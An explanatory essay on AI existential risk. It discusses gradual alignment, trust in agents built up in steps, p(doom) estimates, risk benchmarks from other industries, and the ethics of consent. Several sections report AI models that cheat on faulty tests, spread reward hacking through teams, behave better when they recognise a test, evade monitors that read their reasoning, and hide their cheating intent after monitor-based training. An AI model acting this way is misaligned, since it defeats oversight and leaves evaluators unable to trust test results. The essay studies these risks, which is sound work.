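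Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, so before any system can overpower humanity with some exotic technology, developers will have had systems that could do slightly less impressive things. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready, because training rewards impressive performance and selects against systems that hold back. Researchers can also study the failures they fear most, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers, while models are too weak to do much harm. These weaker systems could help researchers make faster progress on alignment, as well as help developers build stronger systems faster.

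*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, describes how developers could extend trust to AI agents in steps. They would first train agents to do research that takes a human expert about 12 months, which the developers can still check reasonably well. Those agents would then build a system that people can trust with 24-month research tasks. That system would build one that people can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy, and so on. Weaker agents could supervise stronger ones by working in large numbers, or by testing them on questions whose answers have been withheld from them, such as forecasting questions about past events.

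No system in this chain would have to align one much more intelligent than itself. The hope is that a partly aligned system would build a better aligned one, an effect the essay calls a "basin of instruction following". The essay accepts that AI takeover is plausible and that early agents may already scheme against their developers.

One commenter objected that an AI system could learn to write alignment plans that only look convincing. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The same commenter compared the scheme to computer security, where programmers fix old holes while new features open others. PHP, for example, still had two critical flaws after three decades of fixes.

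Alignment could also weaken a little at each step. If it has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, and later systems never repair a loss, its chance of surviving 35 steps is just under half. The step-by-step plan assumes that later systems would repair earlier losses.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks sets out the problem in a way that covers both possibilities. At each level of capability there is some chance of a catastrophe that humanity cannot recover from, and preparation with weaker systems changes that chance. If the chances in successive rounds are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of getting through them all is

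(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

In an invented example, the first round carries a 5 percent risk that humanity does not survive. If better methods halve the risk in each later round, the chance of survival stays above about 90 percent, however many rounds there are. If growing capability doubles the risk each time, the chance of survival falls to about 41 percent after four rounds. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still hold for strong ones, which people cannot work out from the histories of Mars probes and the moon landing.

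Christiano is less hopeful about institutions than about the science. He points out that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He also thought there was a good chance that a takeover would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. In 2019 he had given humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

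### Would a system behave the same once it could win?

The best reason to doubt that lessons will carry over is that an AI system may notice that its situation has changed. Yudkowsky compares relying on its earlier behavior to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars. The same person might return the ten dollars and keep the billion, because only the larger sum is worth stealing. Likewise, if an AI system is too weak to escape, its compliance is little evidence of its goals.

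Models can increasingly tell when people are testing them. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, as Forkast reported. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior did "not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, according to Transformer. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

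An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single task. The model may also have taken the extra line as a hint about what the user wanted.

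Some evidence also suggests that correction works. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security firm Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios in which they could fool the scoring instead of doing the job. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The gap suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating. But Astra, which had the lowest score, often recognizes when it is being tested, so its score is weaker evidence.

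Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model can recognize when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned. A misaligned model misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognize and in none of those it does, while an aligned model always behaves well. If the model never recognizes a test, passing ten in a row lowers the chance that it is misaligned to about one in 9,000. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the same ten passes lower the chance only to about 6 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

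More realistic tests and watching models in everyday use would both help with this problem. Neither would close Yudkowsky's gap, because a model that doesn't know it is being tested may still know that it could not take over the world.

### Failures that spread after people catch them

Finding a failure helps little if it keeps spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

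When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams with a shared record of members' work, even in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 lone agents given that sentence and in 4 of 68 team agents not given it.

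When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, and the cheat they saw was almost always marked as rejected. This may be because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

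The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. Agents were given a second problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

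This is relevant to Carlsmith's correlation advantages, because many agents misbehaved for a shared reason without planning together. It also means a company could test a model alone, find it mostly honest, and then see it cheat in a team. But cheating to pass a faulty test is very different from seeking power. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

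Some results are encouraging. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent of agents still cheated after one warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The study is an example of the learning that Christiano expects, because Vaid could repeat a harmless failure thousands of times, isolate one cause and find a partial remedy.

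### Could preventing small failures make the last one worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument against developers preventing as many failures as they can. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A decent bystander would refuse, because the chalk would take her higher without preventing the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

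The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers find this conclusion highly implausible and challenge anyone who rejects it to say which premise is wrong.

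An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could cause a failure. They think the same problems would defeat most attempts to limit the damage afterwards.

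Another reply is that people learn from failures, so looking only at the first one is a mistake. The philosophers answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every later climb. But refusing the chalk saves the climber only if a small fall stops her from climbing again. If she tries again, she may still fall from the top.

Let *p* be the chance of an eventual catastrophe with safety measures, and *r* the chance of one if people go without them and have a small failure first. Let *S* be the deaths in the small failure and *L* the deaths in the catastrophe. Safety measures lead to fewer expected deaths when

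*p* × *L* < *S* + *r* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *r* + *S*/*L*.

If the small failure kills 10,000 people and the catastrophe kills eight billion, *S*/*L* is about one in 800,000, so the result depends almost entirely on whether *p* is smaller than *r*. The argument against safety therefore holds only if early disasters make people stop, or at least become much more careful. That could happen, but OpenAI and Anthropic both kept building after the break-outs of summer 2026.

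The argument also assumes that all safety measures help AI development continue, as chalk helps a climber go higher. Some measures would instead stop development, such as a rule against building more capable systems until developers can show that the systems are under control. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

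A narrower worry is more convincing, namely that developers can remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect a model's cheating by reading its reasoning. When the researchers trained the model hard enough using the monitor's verdicts, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. The training therefore made the small failures that had served as warnings harder to see.

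### How much time is there for correction?

Even a useful lesson takes time to apply, and AI models improve quickly in the meantime. The evaluator METR tracks this progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that took a year to understand a failure and fix its cause would be applying the fix to models that could handle tasks about ten times as long.

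METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and a system that can do long tasks can't necessarily take over anything. A fix may work just as well on the later models. AI can also speed up repairs, as it did when researchers used it to find the PHP flaws. Christiano expected weaker systems to help with both safety and capability, so faster progress would not necessarily put safety further behind. But he also thought AI could go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, possibly months.

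AI's contribution to AI research could further shorten the time people have with less capable systems. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Marks lists that time among the things that determine how much preparation can achieve, and companies partly control it through how fast they build. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more failures it had found in testing. It said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026).

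## How large is the risk thought to be, and how much risk is accepted elsewhere?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. People often call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Two people with the same p(doom) may disagree, since one may mean extinction within ten years and the other a permanent loss of control at any time. An estimate means little unless it specifies the event, the period and any conditions.

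### Surveys and forecasting panels

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group, without setting a deadline, how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

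Other participants were asked either about the next 100 years only, or about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to the control question was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. This is odd, because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording probably affected the answers too.

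The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the general one, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be more worried than most.

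Kauk put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. This adds little evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had already written, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Forecasting tournaments define events more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran one from June to October 2022, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants included experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2.1 percent among superforecasters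 and 12 percent among experts. For extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent.

The institute's newest panel answered a similar question about a catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. This time it asked for separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

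| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts said 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). An overall figure of this kind depends on how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. If *q* is that probability, and progress is either slow or rapid, then

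P(catastrophe) = *q* × P(catastrophe | rapid) + (1 − *q*) × P(catastrophe | slow).

With the figures for 2050, an overall risk of 2 percent corresponds to a *q* of 25 percent. Someone who accepted the panel's two conditional estimates but thought rapid progress was 75 percent likely would put the overall risk at 4 percent. The calculation is rough because medians may not combine this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

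The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI models would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

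None of these catastrophe figures is an estimate of extinction. The panel would count a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, even though about seven billion people would survive. Its figures also leave out a permanent takeover that killed no one, which would be an existential catastrophe. A closer match comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the site's mean estimate in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

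### What researchers said in autumn 2026

Most of the risk estimates that reached the public that autumn came from individuals. Axios reported Evan Hubinger's estimate, and Geoffrey Irving published his own. Paul Christiano gave two in a lecture, which Futurism covered in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collected several estimates, including one that news reports attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

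| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano | Misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |
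| Williams | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Irving and Christiano both compared the odds to a coin flip, but Irving meant the chance that everyone dies, and Christiano meant the chance of a takeover after reckless development. Christiano's 20 percent for one year is compatible with Hubinger's 10 percent for ten years, because Christiano included outcomes that most people would survive.

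These distinctions are easily lost. Wilkins's article opened by applying the coin-flip odds to "the next year or so", a period Christiano had given only for his 20 percent estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later described this as a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

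Words can be even less precise than numbers. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A listener could have taken "meaningful" to mean 1 percent or 40 percent. The figures he gave in November at least made clear how worried he was.

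### Why the estimates differ so widely

Even people who answer the same question disagree, mostly about what will happen and why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technologists. The conclusions conflicted in 82 percent of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The root of the conflict was a belief about cause and effect in about 40 percent of cases, a forecast in 26 percent, current facts in 19 percent and values in only 11 percent.

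LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and says countermeasures don't help after an irrecoverable failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people often leave their values unspoken, although the method tried to recover unstated premises.

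Familiarity with the arguments may also affect how people judge the risk. Field found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they cannot. Timothy Gowers writes that until recently he held objections that people who had studied the subject could already answer. But concern about the risk could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and to work on it. Gowers also notes that in some circles a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position.

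Moderate disagreements can also multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen, each given the ones before it. A person who thinks each is 90 percent likely gets an overall risk of about 66 percent. At 50 percent each, the result is about 6 percent, and at 10 percent each, it is 0.01 percent. This helps explain how informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of thousands. However, the method can understate the risk because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster, and it can overstate the risk because people who agree to a string of plausible-sounding steps may not have considered how each could fail.

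### Will evidence settle the matter in time?

Irving does not expect it to. He says his 50 percent is not meant to be precise and reflects several basic disputes about AI and its safety that remain open. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that they should act without waiting for answers.

In an August 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He says the leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and watch closely for deception. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human level. If so, success with today's models would not settle the dispute, and the decisive evidence would come only from the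 systems that make a mistake irreversible.

A 2023 experiment shows how hard it is to settle the dispute by discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Koçak and colleagues report that the two sides' views moved only slightly closer together.

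Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful in principle, because evidence can settle forecasts and research can test beliefs about causes. For example, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. These findings settle part of the argument about speed, but not whether people can control what they build.

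A serious accident might change more minds. The institute's 2026 panel considered an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Its median expert thought there was a 62 percent chance of one by 2050 and, if it happened, even odds that it would happen by 2035. On these figures, the chance by 2035 is about 31 percent, so Irving's ten years would probably pass without such an event. Even if one occurred, people might learn little from a power grid failure about whether they could control a superintelligence.

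### What can a personal probability show?

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford criticizes figures of this kind, suggesting that people who can't keep all the complications in their heads make up a number instead.

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. A meteorologist's 10 percent forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days they cover. Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check them.

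Survival would barely help either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, the observer's confidence in the first expert should fall only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47 percent.

Success at other kinds of forecasting is some evidence of good judgment, but it is unclear how much of that skill carries over. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how that accuracy declines on less traditional ones. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, whose records come from short-term questions with clear answers.

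A personal probability is still useful for learning how worried someone is and checking whether their views are consistent. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance within ten years, for example, cannot consistently give it 5 percent within 50. A 10 percent estimate from someone who works on these systems also shows that they do not regard the danger as negligible, which matters when their employer is asking for trust. It does not show that the true risk is 10 percent rather than 1 or 30. How to act on such an uncertain figure is a separate problem, but a rough figure may be enough to tell whether a risk is anywhere near the levels that other industries accept.

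### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Regulators of other dangerous technologies do set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses benchmarks, for each year a reactor operates, of a one in 10,000 chance of damage to its core and a one in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactive material. Under these benchmarks, the containment building should prevent such a release in most cases of core damage.

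For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1 limits the probability of each catastrophic failure, one that would usually destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard, to about one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit comes from dividing a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such failures together by an assumed 100 possible failures.

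US launch regulations, in section 450.101 of the aviation and space code, limit the risk that each launch may pose to the public. The expected number of casualties, counting deaths and serious injuries, must not exceed one in 10,000, and the chance that any particular person becomes a casualty must not exceed one in a million.

The lower end of Hubinger's estimate, 10 percent over ten years, is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. That is roughly 100 times the benchmark for reactor core damage and 1,000 times the benchmark for a large early release. The forecasting panel's much lower estimate, 2 percent by 2050, is about one in 1,200 a year, still eight times the core-damage benchmark.

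A passenger who spent ten years continuously in the air would fly for about 87,600 hours. If the aircraft only just met the target for all catastrophic failures combined, the passenger's risk of being in one would be about 0.9 percent. Hubinger's ten-year figure is more than 11 times as high, and it applies to everyone, not just passengers.

These comparisons are limited because the nuclear benchmarks apply to a single reactor, whereas Hubinger's figure covers the whole AI industry. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the US benchmarks, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 percent a year, and the chance of a large early release about 0.4 percent. Hubinger's 1 percent lies between the two, but it refers to a more severe outcome, since even a large release of radiation would leave nearly everyone in the world alive.

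The acceptable risk also depends on how regulators count the harm. Each person's risk of dying in a human extinction equals the probability of extinction, so the launch rule's individual limit would permit a chance of one in a million. The rule's collective limit applies to the expected number of deaths, which is that probability multiplied by more than eight billion. To meet it, the chance of extinction would have to be below about one in 80 trillion. The regulators wrote these limits for falling debris and give no guidance on which to use for humanity as a whole.

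The numbers also come from different methods. Engineers calculate the risk of an aircraft failure from tests of parts and long experience with similar designs. They can still be wrong, but others can check their work. The AI figures are judgments about systems that don't yet exist, so they are less reliable, but that is no reason to think they are too high. An aircraft manufacturer that could offer only a personal judgment that its design was safe would not get permission to carry passengers.

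### The calculation before the first atomic test

Scientists have at least once tried to calculate the chance that their own project would kill everyone. The Manhattan Project physicists in Des Browne's example feared that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in it. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. They could not test this by experiment, but they knew enough physics to compare the two rates, and found the gas would lose energy faster.

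The best-known figure comes from Arthur Compton, who led part of the project. Later accounts disagree about whether his limit was three in a million or one in three million; the first is nine times as large. Both go back to a conversation that the novelist Pearl S. Buck described in The American Weekly in 1959. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage, in which Compton would have stopped if the chance of the explosion vaporizing the Earth was "more than approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure turned out to be slightly less. Three in a million is therefore right, both as his limit and as the approximate result.

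It is less clear that anyone calculated such a probability. The words are Buck's, written many years after the events, although Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed them. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had been any such figure. He said ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physicists were less absolute in their written report, dated 1946, the year after the test. Its last sentence, which Häggström (2025) quotes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls further work on the subject "highly desirable".

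Compton told Buck that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He therefore had a limit on that risk that he would not raise even to defeat Hitler. But the limit, three in a million, was not especially cautious, since with a world population of 2.3 billion it amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that AI companies calculate a similar number before building superintelligence. He called the probability that people lose control of the AI the "Compton constant". The Guardian reported Compton's own figure as one in three million. Tegmark thought that companies should not rely on feeling confident, and that if several of them published calculations that agreed, governments could more easily agree on common safety rules. He estimated that a race to build such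 systems had a more than 90 percent chance of ending in loss of control.

He based his estimate partly on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper he wrote with Joshua Engels and two other colleagues. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI and a stronger one, and gave the two sides ratings like those of chess players. When the ratings were 400 points apart, oversight succeeded at most about 52 percent of the time in their examples. In chess, the higher-rated player would expect to score about 91 percent with that gap.

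Tegmark's team had to assume that the results of a few games would carry over to the supervision of a superintelligence, whereas the Manhattan Project physicists could work from measured properties of nitrogen. If rival companies made different assumptions, their constants could differ as much as the personal estimates do now. But the companies would have to publish those assumptions, so outsiders could at least see where the calculations differed.

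Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when people feared that a new particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. One team calculated that the chance of disaster was at most two in 100 million, and called this a safe limit. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that it still implied up to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on the acceptable risk well in advance. That principle applies to AI companies too, whatever limit is chosen.

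### Who may accept such a risk for everyone?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent if the reward was learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, and with today's population it means about 160 million expected deaths. Häggström reports that Aaronson defends his position by arguing that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them. If so, refusing to build AI also carries a risk of extinction, which may be greater than 2 percent.

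Häggström gives no figure of his own, but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 50 releases would be about 36 percent. To keep the total risk within 2 percent, the risk from each of the 50 would have to stay below about 0.04 percent. Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole, so if one company's product carried that much risk, any risk from its competitors or its own next model would exceed the limit.

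A Faust parameter is a personal preference, but the risk falls on everyone. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

In medicine, such cases require the patient's informed consent. Applied to AI, this rule would give every person a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused, more than 8,000 people would block the project. The same rule would have stopped most large technologies, because nearly all of them impose some risk on people who never agreed to it. Delay also harms people, and a seriously ill person hoping for a cure could object to it just as strongly. Häggström therefore rejects individual consent as a standard for projects on this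 scale. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that any weaker arrangement should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

Häggström proposes collective consent instead. He thinks it would require democratic elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw none of this. His proposal avoids the veto, but American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria, so a vote in the countries that have leading AI companies would not be enough. Giving everyone else a say would require some form of international agreement. Patients can also withdraw consent halfway through a treatment, but a public that approved superintelligence could do so only while people could still switch it off.

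Scientists who want to send radio messages to possible alien civilizations have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Critics fear that a message could attract a hostile reply and endanger everyone. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body broadly representative of humankind should decide whether to send such messages. The principle never took effect, and AI Impacts found a record of a message sent as recently as 2017.

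## How should a small or unknown chance of losing everything be weighed?

People who agree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to do, because they weigh that chance by different rules. Some multiply it by the number of deaths. Others reject any option that could end in ruin, or compare options only by their worst outcomes. The choice of rule matters most when the probability is tiny or nobody can estimate it with confidence.

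### Multiplying the probability by the loss

The standard rule in economics is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If releasing an AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the release causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. A developer could still justify the release by this rule if the model would save more than 8,000 lives, perhaps by speeding up medical research. At a risk of 1 percent, it would have to save more than 80 million lives.

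Those sums count only people alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys all the generations that might have followed. Bostrom put a number on those generations by supposing that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about a century:

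10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

On this count, the same one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so no benefit to the living could make up for it. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. But the rule does not determine whether to build AI, because releasing a model would save lives in expectation if it reduced the risk of extinction from other causes by more than one in a million.

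Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, and objects that the numbers are inflated. Bostrom's figure assumes that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it then gets through ten million centuries without another. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's figure at 15 to 20 percent. If the risk in every century is *r*, and *N* people live in each, the expected number of future lives is about

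*N* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

With Bostrom's population of a billion and a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity gains only 4 billion expected future lives by surviving this century. The result is awkward for pessimists, because the more dangerous they think later centuries will be, the less humanity gains by surviving this one.

Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay as large as the Earth could support. Fertility has fallen below replacement level in most developed countries, and the researchers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that, if it settles at around 1.66 births per woman worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The assumptions make an enormous difference to what a one-in-a-million risk of extinction costs:

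| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people, with 20% extinction risk in every century | 4 billion | 4,000 |
| Future people, on the fertility projection | 20–30 billion | 20,000–30,000 |
| Future people, with 1% extinction risk in every century | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| Future people, with no further catastrophe for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |

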